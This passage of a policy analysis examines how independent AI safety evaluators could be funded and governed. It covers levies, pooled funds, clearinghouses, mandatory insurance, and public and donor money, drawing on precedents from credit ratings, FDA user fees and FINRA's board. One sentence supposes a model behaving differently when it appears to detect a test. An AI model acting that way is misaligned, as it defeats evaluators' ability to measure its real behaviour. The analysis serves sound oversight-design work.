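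Some companies that would pay this levy, such as Google, both sell computing power and build their own models. That matters less than it would under a voluntary scheme, because Google could not withhold the money. A more practical problem is that some developers run models on their own chips, and Thomas does not say whether they would count as their own providers. If they didn't, the levy would fall mainly on developers who rent computing power.

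A percentage levy also ties the SRO's income to the industry's growth. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, but an SRO that did so would reduce its own budget if spending on computing fell. Setting the minimum in dollars would remove most of the incentive to avoid a slowdown.

A pooled fund would not need a new law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, would start the fund with the first round of money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels the paper cites, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what a large listed company pays its financial auditor. An independent non-profit would run the fund,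 select the evaluators and pay them. It would move evaluators to a different developer after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

If six developers contributed equally to a voluntary fund that spread any loss evenly, each would have a sixth of the leverage over an evaluator that it would have by paying the evaluator directly. For example, suppose each developer paid $30 million a year, for a total of $180 million, and one left because it disliked a report. An evaluator with a $6 million grant would lose $1 million. It would have lost all $6 million if that developer had been paying it directly.

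However, the fund's managers, who decide which evaluator gets the next assignment, would have lost $30 million, a sixth of their budget. They may find it easier to drop one strict evaluator than to accept that loss. A pool can therefore move the pressure from the evaluator to the managers, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. If all six developers object to the same expensive test, they can also jointly threaten to close the fund.

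A voluntary pool removes much of any one company's leverage over evaluators, but the industry as a whole keeps its leverage. A compulsory levy weakens that too, because companies that want to pay less have to persuade a legislature or a supervisor, which is slower and more public than not renewing a contribution. Neither arrangement gives evaluators a right to see unreleased models, so a developer could still punish a harsh report by withholding access.

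### Assigning auditors through a clearinghouse

Fund managers have less room to favour lenient evaluators if a neutral procedure decides who audits whom. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to do this. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance a group of accredited auditors. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so auditors could no longer win their next job by pleasing the developer they were judging.

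An opt-in scheme still lets the developer choose whether to have such an audit at all, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out. If customers could see who had joined, they might treat staying out as a sign that a developer expects a bad report, and most developers would then feel they had to join. This depends on customers caring enough to go elsewhere. Governments could help by buying only from developers that take part.

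The US Congress came close to creating a similar system for credit ratings. Agencies had given top ratings to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages, and more than 90% of those rated in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk. In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board, under the SEC, that would assign an agency to give each new structured finance product (a security backed by a pool of loans) its first rating. Investors would hold most of the board's seats. Franken (2013) explained in *Credit Rating Agencies* that the board would assign work first by capacity and expertise, and later also by track record, so that agencies would win business by being accurate.

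The Senate passed the amendment 64 to 35, but it was dropped in negotiations with the House. According to Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, Congressman Barney Frank removed it because he thought too many questions about its consequences remained open. Dyess also blames an outcry from the rating industry. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, contained a substitute, section 939F.

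Section 939F let the SEC decide whether an assignment system was needed. According to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), the SEC had two years to study the idea. It then had to create a system by rule, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" for the public interest or investors. If it did act, it had to adopt the Senate's version unless it found that an alternative would serve the public and investors better.

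The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012. They found that random assignment could reduce the conflict of interest but might fail because issuers could still shop around for extra ratings (Congressional Research Service, *Credit Rating Agencies*, 2024). Franken complained that the study listed the pros and cons of each option without choosing one. At a public roundtable in May 2013, an S&P representative warned that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. An executive of a smaller agency supported rotating assignments.

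The SEC never proposed an assignment rule, but in August 2014 it adopted other rules for rating agencies, covering disclosure, internal controls and the influence of sales staff on ratings. Commissioner Stein (2014), in *Statement by Commissioner Kara M. Stein on Credit Rating Agencies*, welcomed these rules but said that work on the basic conflicts in how agencies are paid was "far from complete".

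The plan seems to have failed because the SEC could decline to act and the companies with most to lose had years to argue against it after the financial crisis faded. The SEC estimated that in 2011 three agencies held about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings. No trial had shown that assigned ratings were worse. A law creating an AI clearinghouse would be harder to stall if it required evaluators to be assigned from a fixed date instead of asking an agency to consider it.

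Lawmakers could answer the staff's valid objection about shopping more easily in AI than in bond ratings. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing one evaluator and a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. If only the assigned evaluator's result counts under the law, the chance stays at 20% however many others the developer hires. Bond investors can rely on any rating they like. Dyess argues that the ratings board would have had to require issuers to use its ratings.

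Lighter reforms, such as rotation, look weaker. The head of a mortgage investment company suggested at the roundtable that no agency should rate two deals in a row from the same issuer. Dyess replies that this only shifts an agency's attention from the next deal to the one after it. Rotating AI evaluators would have the same weakness if developers chose the replacements, though Koivula and Tlaie's fund would avoid it by choosing them itself.

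The SEC had also tried making issuers share their data so that other agencies could publish unpaid ratings as a check on the paid ones. Franken said this had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the SEC staff's study. He also cited a commissioner's remark that a negative unpaid rating may be a poor way to win business from issuers. Independent testers of AI models would have a similar reason to avoid negative findings if they hoped to work for the developers later, so any system of independent checks needs its own funding.

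Assignment also requires enough evaluators. If only two organisations can test for a certain biological risk, the developer already knows it will get one of them. A small group of evaluators can also resist rules it dislikes. The Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to liability for misstatements when their ratings appeared in issuers' filings. The three largest agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings, which threatened to shut down the market for securities backed by pools of loans. The SEC backed down and granted an exemption, which was still in force in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

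### Mandatory insurance

Insurers have a more direct reason to want an accurate report, because they pay if something goes wrong. In the AI Frontiers essay on developers hiring their own referees, the Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would pay for whatever evaluation it needed to set the premium.

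Suppose a policy pays up to $300 million and costs the developer $20 million a year. If an evaluator reports that the chance of a full claim is 5% a year, the insurer expects to pay out an average of $15 million a year, leaving $5 million before other costs. But if the true chance is 10%, the insurer will pay out an average of $30 million and lose $10 million a year. A report that understates the risk costs the insurer money, so the insurer has a reason to hire an evaluator who won't understate it.

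An insurer may pay for safety work that no developer would fund alone. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, a benefit that its owner has little reason to count but a company insuring the whole street does. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of American car insurers, who paid for a highway safety institute, set up in 1959, whose crash tests have long influenced how carmakers design their vehicles.

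However, car insurers had many crashes to learn from, and AI has a much shorter record, as CSIS explains. Generative AI fails three of the nine criteria that insurers use to judge new risks. Insurers cannot tell how often losses will happen or how large they could become, and they cannot see how their clients use and control AI, so the 5% and 10% in the example would be little more than guesses.

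CSIS wants governments to fix the lack of information by licensing independent verification organisations. The Institute for Law and AI suggests insurance as an alternative to developer-paid verifiers. Insurers would probably need some of the same verifiers, but the verifiers would then do similar work for a client who loses money when they miss something.

The size of possible losses is a harder problem. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million would bear 3% of a $10 billion disaster, so it would have good reason to prevent ordinary accidents but much less reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst ones. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, so an insurer could not rely on only a few clients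 making claims at a time.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. This would make insurance easier to buy, but taxpayers would cover some of the losses that insurers most need to worry about. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds instead. A separate company holds investors' money in safe assets while the developer pays them regular interest, and the investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The bonds would raise more capital and give investors a reason to demand good evaluations, but they couldn't compensate people for a disaster that also destroys the financial system.

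Insurers also want to keep their clients. There are only a few frontier developers, and a strict insurer could lose one to a competitor with easier conditions. The insurer might instead charge a higher premium without making the developer fix the problem. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says that insurers still had not developed the verification methods they needed to make clients safer rather than just charge for the risk. Rare losses also make a careless underwriter look good. If the chance of a claim is 10% each year, there is a 59% chance of no claims in five years, and by then the underwriter may have collected several bonuses.

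Insurers may not want to cover frontier AI developers. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Those exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, but they suggest that insurers are reluctant to cover the companies that make it. If Congress required developers to buy a policy that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban frontier development.

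### Government money

Public funding removes the evaluator's need to please a paying customer. Congress funds an agency, whose staff do the tests. The main US example is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about as much as one company's smallest contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's fund.

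ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. It relies on two anonymous former government officials. A new director lost the job within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs CAISSI temporarily. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

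A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

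Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be changed or muted to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but outsiders are unlikely to notice if the centre does not publish. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, complains of similar secrecy in the White House's framework for testing frontier models, which does not disclose its criteria or the companies it covers. If developers have influence with the White House, they can affect a publicly funded evaluator without paying it.

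Congress could once protect an agency from some of this pressure by limiting the president's power to fire its leaders. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump had not accused her of any of these. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* it sided with the president. Thomas concludes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

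After this decision, a new agency with an independent commission would protect an AI evaluator much less than it once would have. The head of a federal clearinghouse would probably be exposed to removal too. Thomas therefore relies on the SRO's private board for independence, because the president could not remove its members. The Federation of American Scientists also worries about *Slaughter*, but wants Congress to preserve a meaningful role for federal agencies in overseeing private auditors.

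A private board would still face some political pressure. Under Thomas's plan, the government supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget, and the president could fire the supervisor's leaders. Thomas would limit the supervisor's power to edit rules and let courts review disputes. The minimum levy would also help, because a president who wanted a weaker SRO could not cut its funding below that minimum without changing the law.

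### Donors with a stake in developers

Philanthropic funding avoids both the developer's fee and the president's control, but donors can stop giving. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The newsletter is unsigned and elsewhere gives the same $336 million figure for two different totals, but its figures for Redwood come from tax filings. Redwood kept operating by spending its savings, which a smaller evaluator might not have had.

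Some donors also own shares in the companies their grantees evaluate. A donor with $100 million in a developer's shares would lose $1 million if a harsh report lowered the share price by 1%. Even if the donor never complains, an evaluator that knows about the shares may soften a report to protect its next grant.

The newsletter's main example is SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices. Its primary funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings. However, SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which simple favouritism would not easily explain. Anthropic may come first because it has the best practices, but the conflict of interest exists either way, and readers cannot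 tell from the scores alone whether it had any effect.

The largest funder in the field, Coefficient Giving, has similar ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this had influenced grants. More money from people with ties to Anthropic may be coming, because its seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. Much of that wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares, so an evaluator that expected gifts from the co-founders would have a reason to hope the shares did well.

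People with equity in a developer may still be good donors. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since insiders know more about the risks and some are willing to support checks that could cost them money. METR refuses gifts from such employees. A rule based on employment does not cover outside investors such as Tallinn or former employees who kept their shares, but a rule based on what donors own would.

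### Comparing the four designs

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered ways to pay for AI auditing but recommended no single model, because the evidence is too limited. The Gujarat experiment cannot show which of its changes mattered most. The SEC decided not to try assigned ratings, so nobody knows how they would have performed. Policymakers could combine the designs, for example by using a levy to pay for audits that a clearinghouse assigns, and could run a trial before making a permanent choice.

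| Design | Path of the money | Who assigns the work | Incentive removed | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy or pooled fund | Computing providers or developers pay an SRO or fund, which pays staff or evaluators | SRO or fund managers | Pleasing one developer to keep its fee | Pleasing the industry as a whole, especially if payment is voluntary |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance accredited auditors | Clearinghouse | Competing for a developer's next contract | Staying out to avoid a bad report; pleasing the officials who assign work |
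| Mandatory insurance | Developer pays a premium, and the insurer pays for evaluation | Insurer | Hiding faults that would lead to insured claims | Ignoring losses above the policy limit; relaxing conditions to keep clients |
| Public or philanthropic money | Taxpayers fund an agency, or donors fund an evaluator | Agency or evaluator, if it can get access | Depending on developers' fees | Pleasing the president, or donors who may own shares in developers |

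## How funders influence what is tested

An evaluator can report every result truthfully and still mislead readers if nobody paid for the test that would have found the problem. This can happen even when the developer does not choose the evaluator, because whoever controls the money, whether a fund, an insurer or a government, has some say over which risks the evaluator examines and what counts as a pass.

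Funders' influence over what is tested is hard to detect because it leaves no false reading for a back-check to catch. In Gujarat, a second technician who repeated an auditor's measurements could show that the auditor had misreported particulate matter, but could not have shown anything about a pollutant that was not on the list to be measured.

### Ways to narrow a test

The simplest way for funders to influence what is tested is to earmark a grant. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $6 million, and its funders have reserved $5 million of it for tests of biological and cyber abilities. That leaves $1 million for every other risk, even if the evaluator's staff come to think one of those is more urgent. Funders may do this without having anything to hide, perhaps because they worry most about biology.

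A budget ceiling matters most for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, an evaluator that can afford 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once, while one that can afford 3,000 runs has a 95% chance. At $200 per run, the smaller test costs $100,000 and the larger one $600,000. A developer that pays for the smaller test will probably get an accurate report that the evaluator saw no failures.

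Whether a model passes a safety test depends on the pass threshold as well as the score. A model that correctly answers 62% of the questions on a test of dangerous laboratory knowledge passes if the maximum allowed score is 70% but fails if it is 60%. A developer that helps to set the threshold may already know roughly how its next model will score.

Developers can also supply the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, says outside assessors may confirm a developer's own evaluations, apply methods they choose, or lend the developer extra expertise. Rerunning the developer's tests can expose scoring errors or results that change with small changes in wording, but an assessor who does only this is unlikely to find a risk that the developer never thought to test. In the Forum's account, developers decide which of these roles assessors play, and engage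 them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them to tell it what is worth testing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this problem among policymakers, who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies that have their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with these companies was like debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more.

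### Evidence from interviews and news reports

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about industry influence in early 2024, before any of the 2026 proposals existed. Of the 17 interviews, two were with current or former congressional staff, five with people from universities and research organisations, six with US civil society, and four with European or British think tanks. Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, academic research in 10, and information management, in which companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones, in nine. Social or intellectual status and the media came up in seven each.

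The interviewees described several ways companies set the agenda. Companies host workshops for policymakers on which harms matter most, and they publish voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for regulation. They also promote measures that stand in for larger problems. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often do good.

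These counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewers showed people a table of possible channels before asking about them, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random, and it left out developers' own staff, who might have explained the same workshops differently.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in news coverage. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. One mechanism is standard-setting by a consortium that excludes other interested groups, which is close to what critics fear from a standards authority founded by three developers.

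They then applied the list to 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms for another 44, and none of the same for the other 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances.

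So much initial disagreement suggests the categories are hard to apply, although discussion resolved some simple mistakes. The results also depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because reporters write about what is new or visible.

Birhane and colleagues say that their work does not measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. Under the definition of capture used earlier, most of their 249 instances are evidence of attempted influence. News coverage is also unlikely to reveal that an evaluation was narrowed, because it seldom reports on tests that nobody commissioned. Both studies are more useful for suggesting where funders might distort what evaluators test than for estimating how often they do.

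### Drug-review fees

Drug regulation provides stronger evidence, because companies have helped to pay for it since 1992 and some approved drugs later turn out to be dangerous. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval of a new drug, and they also negotiate the agency's performance goals.

The FDA's user fee cycle lasts five years. According to American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*, the FDA holds public meetings, negotiates a draft "commitment letter" with the industry, and invites public comment before sending the final package to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) note that Congress must pass a new law before the current authority expires on 30 September 2027. If it doesn't, the FDA can no longer collect the fees.

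The FDA published the latest draft letter, covering fiscal years 2028 to 2032, in August 2026, after months of negotiation with the industry. On 28 January, according to the agency's minutes (FDA, 2026), its staff met two trade groups, PhRMA and BIO, whose delegations included people from Johnson & Johnson and Amgen. The two sides agreed on wording about the safety of drugs already on the market, and agreed in principle on the resources for that work. In separate finance talks, according to the FDA, the industry accepted the estimated cost of four outside assessments and asked for more detail on the agency's payroll.

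Drug companies that pay fees to the FDA help decide what the agency tries hardest to do well, and much of that concerns speed. The fees do not buy approval for a particular drug, because the company pays for the review whatever the FDA decides, and Congress sets the legal standard a drug must meet. The FDA can collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set baseline, so the fees cannot simply replace public money.

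Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes FDA plans to prioritise companies' questions about important trials and to study how to reduce avoidable rejections and missed deadlines. A drug safety goal is also set as a deadline, with the FDA to respond within 90 days to 90% of the methods companies propose for assessing their programmes to manage serious drug risks.

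Deadlines can help patients who are waiting for a drug that works. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, asked whether they also had drawbacks. He and his colleagues compared drugs approved near the FDA's deadlines with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later gave it a "black box" warning, its most serious kind, or if it left the market.

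The first version of the study, published in March 2008, found severe problems in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA pointed out errors, and Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, in which 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

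Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few corrections can noticeably change the result. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from 2 to 18 points. The link is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

The FDA first said it could not replicate the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected figures counted as near-deadline, so Carpenter and Throckmorton were probably using different definitions.

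The dispute continued after 2008. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a larger analysis, found that decisions clustered just before deadlines, and linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 study.

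Rushed reviews may explain the gap, but it may also arise because complicated drugs take longer to review and are more likely to cause trouble later. The raw percentages can't separate these explanations because the comparison group combines drugs approved early with drugs approved late. They also can't show that fees were to blame, since a regulator funded entirely by taxpayers might face the same pressure if Congress gave it the same deadlines. The fees are relevant because the industry obtained the deadlines in return for paying them.

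An AI standards body could strike a similar bargain. Hassabis's plan gives testers up to 30 days before a release, and developers who paid for the body would want that window to be short and predictable. The body would first cut or shorten long tests, such as those that look for rare failures or watch how an agent behaves over several weeks. The draft FDA letter would let the agency extend a deadline once, by three months, when a factory inspection finds problems. An AI evaluator could also be allowed to extend its deadline when an early result needs more work.

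### Which AI risks outside evaluators examine

Nobody appears to have counted outside evaluations by type of risk, so the evidence about which risks they cover most is indirect. The Frontier Model Forum draws its examples mainly from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that carry out AI research autonomously. Hassabis's proposed tests would initially cover much the same risks, plus deception.

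Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a wide range of risks, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as AI addiction and chatbots that facilitate self-harm. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public. Nguyen and colleagues add that an industry-funded body might ignore public concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality.

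Some writers attribute these gaps to industry. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills, and that corporate initiatives and technical research have too much influence over what counts as AI safety. The ethics researcher whom Wei and colleagues interviewed complained that a focus on generated text and images let developers avoid questions about police, military and surveillance uses.

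Evaluators may concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks because those could do the most damage. A developer trying to avoid trouble would not obviously choose biological and cyber tests, because a bad result could delay a release. METR accepts no money from developers and still works mainly on the risk of losing control of AI agents, so developers' fees cannot explain its focus, but its donors' priorities might. A foundation that worries about catastrophe will tend to fund tests for it, so a funder can set the agenda even when industry has no part in it.

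Ease of measurement probably also affects what is tested. An evaluator can score a model on a hacking exercise in an afternoon. Researchers would have to follow users for months, probably with data that only the developer holds, to find out whether the same model makes people dependent on it. The difference in difficulty is smaller than it looks, though, because a convenient test may measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that a biology test may measure general knowledge of microbiology, and that a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles.

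Severity and measurability don't explain the neglect of organisational practice very well. A developer that ignores its own safety team could cause any of the disasters the technical tests look for, and auditors in other industries routinely read internal records and interview staff. The likelier obstacle is that an audit of organisational practice requires the company to open its files and may embarrass named managers. METR's pilot assessment of agents inside frontier companies shows that at least some of this work is possible when developers cooperate. Industry influence therefore explains the lack of organisational audits fairly well, but the lack of research on social harms less well.

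Comparing evaluators with different funding would provide better evidence. If evaluators paid by developers tested fewer sensitive subjects than evaluators of similar size and expertise paid by charities or governments, the case for industry influence would be much stronger. The comparison would still have to account for specialisation, because an evaluator that wants to study cyberattacks may look for a funder who shares that interest.

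### Separate money for standards and tools

Nguyen and colleagues propose letting industry fund testing but not the rules. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. They suggest, for example, pairing RAND, for its experience with national security and classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights.

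The division makes sense because tools are expensive and relatively easy to inspect. If many evaluators use the same software, they can compare results, and any of them may notice that it favors developers. A biased specification is harder to catch because all the evaluators who follow it faithfully will miss the same risk.

Writing specifications should also be much cheaper than testing. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, a staff of 20 would cost $20 million a year. That is still twice the yearly budget of the government's existing testing centre, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would pay. Their rule that no money generated by an AI company should influence the standards seems to exclude a levy on those companies, and perhaps also gifts from people who became rich on developers' shares. Tax revenue is the obvious alternative, but it would expose the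 standards to the political pressures that the government centre already faces.

Paying for tools also gives industry some influence over what is tested. If the specification requires tests for both cyberattack skills and emotional dependence, but companies fund excellent software only for the first, evaluators with limited time will test for cyberattack skills. To prevent this, the people who write the specifications could also decide which tools the industry must pay for, and in what order. Nguyen and colleagues partly address the problem by asking for protected funding for assessments of rights such as privacy.

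Even when public money pays for specifications, the people who write them still have to learn what the newest models can do, and may learn it from the companies that built them. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and greater access to policymaking for groups outside industry. One of their interviewees thought the stage before anyone drafts a proposal might matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. For an evaluator, that would mean consulting outside scientists and affected groups before choosing its risk categories, and publishing what developers asked it to add or remove.

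### Pre-registration and the right to widen scope

Medical researchers register their trials before they see the results, which makes it harder to change the plan to suit those results. An AI evaluator could do the same by recording which risks it will test, how many runs it will make, and which scores would count as a failure. In the earlier example, the developer could not move the limit from 60% to 70% after its model had scored 62%. Readers could also see whether the evaluator had planned ten tests and reported only seven.

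If an evaluator published its full test plan in advance, a developer could train its model to pass. The evaluator could instead leave a sealed copy with a third party, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the document that would change if anyone altered the text. After testing, the evaluator would release the plan without any dangerous details, and the third party could confirm that the evaluator had followed it.

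Pre-registration does not fix a test plan that was too narrow from the start. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge. If a tester looking for cyber abilities notices that a model behaves differently when it seems to detect a test, the tester should be free to investigate. Pre-registration and this flexibility can work together if the evaluator may add tests but must give a public reason for dropping any, and if its report identifies which tests were added later.

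An evaluator that is free to run unplanned tests also needs the money to run them. Suppose it has a fixed contract of $600,000 and expects costs of $550,000. An unplanned $100,000 test would turn a $50,000 profit into a $50,000 loss, so the evaluator has a reason not to run it even if its contract allows it to. A reserve of 20% on top of the fee, or $120,000, would cover the test, provided that the evaluator could spend it without the developer's consent and had to return whatever it did not use. Developers could fairly object to an audit with no limit on its cost or length, and a fixed reserve would set a limit.

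## Board seats and who fills them

The board of a standing AI standards body would decide whether evaluators got such a reserve, and would settle most other questions that funders might want to influence. FINRA is the obvious case to study because both Hassabis and Google want to copy it. Its board has also become contentious because FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to let industry hold the majority of seats.

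### What a board controls

FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* give its board of governors "all powers necessary" for running the organisation. The board adopts rules, which then go to the SEC, and can grant exemptions from them. It hires the chief executive, who runs the staff that inspects brokers. The board also controls FINRA's finances. It approved the 2026 budget, according to FINRA's *Board of Governors December Meeting* (2025). At its next meeting, in March, it approved five rule proposals and the use of the previous year's fines (FINRA, 2026).

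The board has a less direct influence over contested cases. A broker that disputes a penalty can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. FINRA's *Proposed Rule Change Relating to National Adjudicatory Council Composition, Member Terms* (2016) proposed a council of 15 with more non-industry than industry members. But a committee of the main board nominates those members, and the board of a FINRA subsidiary appoints them. Everyone on the subsidiary's board also sits on the main board. Whoever controls the main board can therefore influence who hears the appeals.

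An AI safety evaluator's board would have similar powers over the pass threshold for a biological-risk test, the test's budget, and appeals by developers whose models failed.

### Counting the votes

Thomas's plan for an AI self-regulatory organisation uses FINRA's board as its reference point. Thomas reports that the board has 12 public governors, who have no material business ties to the industry, and 10 industry governors, who do. FINRA lists 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive. The figure of 12 may come from a press release reposted in Mondo Visione's *FINRA Announces Appointment of Four New Board Governors* (2026), which describes a 22-member board but lists 23 seats. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) gives a range of 22 to 25 members, with any extra seats going to public governors.

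The chief executive probably votes too, because the by-laws count the chief executive as a governor and let a majority of governors at a meeting decide. By contrast, FINRA's *Qualifications* rule for the subsidiary's board expressly makes the chief executive a non-voting member.

FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors but make up only half the board. With 11 public governors on a board of 22, the vote would be tied if the chief executive sided with industry, and the motion would fail. A twelfth public governor, on a board of 23, would let the public governors outvote the industry governors and the chief executive combined.

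Even a few public governors who side with industry can reverse the result. The table lists public votes first and leaves out the chief executive.

| Board | Everyone votes with their own group | One public governor sides with industry | Two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's current seats | 11–10 | 10–11 | 9–12 |
| The seats Thomas reports | 12–10 | 11–11 | 10–12 |
| Largest board under FINRA's 2026 proposal | 9–10 | 8–11 | 7–12 |
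| Smallest board under the proposal | 5–7 | 4–8 | 3–9 |

Absences can also give industry a majority. A FINRA board meeting requires a majority of governors, including at least half of the public ones. A meeting of six public governors and all ten industry governors would therefore be valid, and industry would have four more votes. A rule requiring public governors to outnumber industry governors at each vote, as well as in the full membership, would close this gap.

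### Nomination, terms and removal

Brokerage firms elect seven of FINRA's ten industry governors. Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three, so large firms cannot take every seat. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward.

Sitting governors, almost half of them from industry, choose the next public governors, so the public has no vote on who represents it. The main protection is that the nominating committee must have at least as many public as industry members and cannot include the chief executive. But if the committee has four of each, one public member who sides with industry gives industry a five-to-three majority.

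Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row, and about a third of the terms end each year. Removing a governor early takes the votes of two-thirds of those in office, or 15 on a board of 22. Industry governors and the chief executive together have 11 votes, so they would need four public governors to join them in removing a critic. It would be much easier to wait for the critic's term to end and appoint someone more agreeable.

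### The 1996 order and the 2026 proposal

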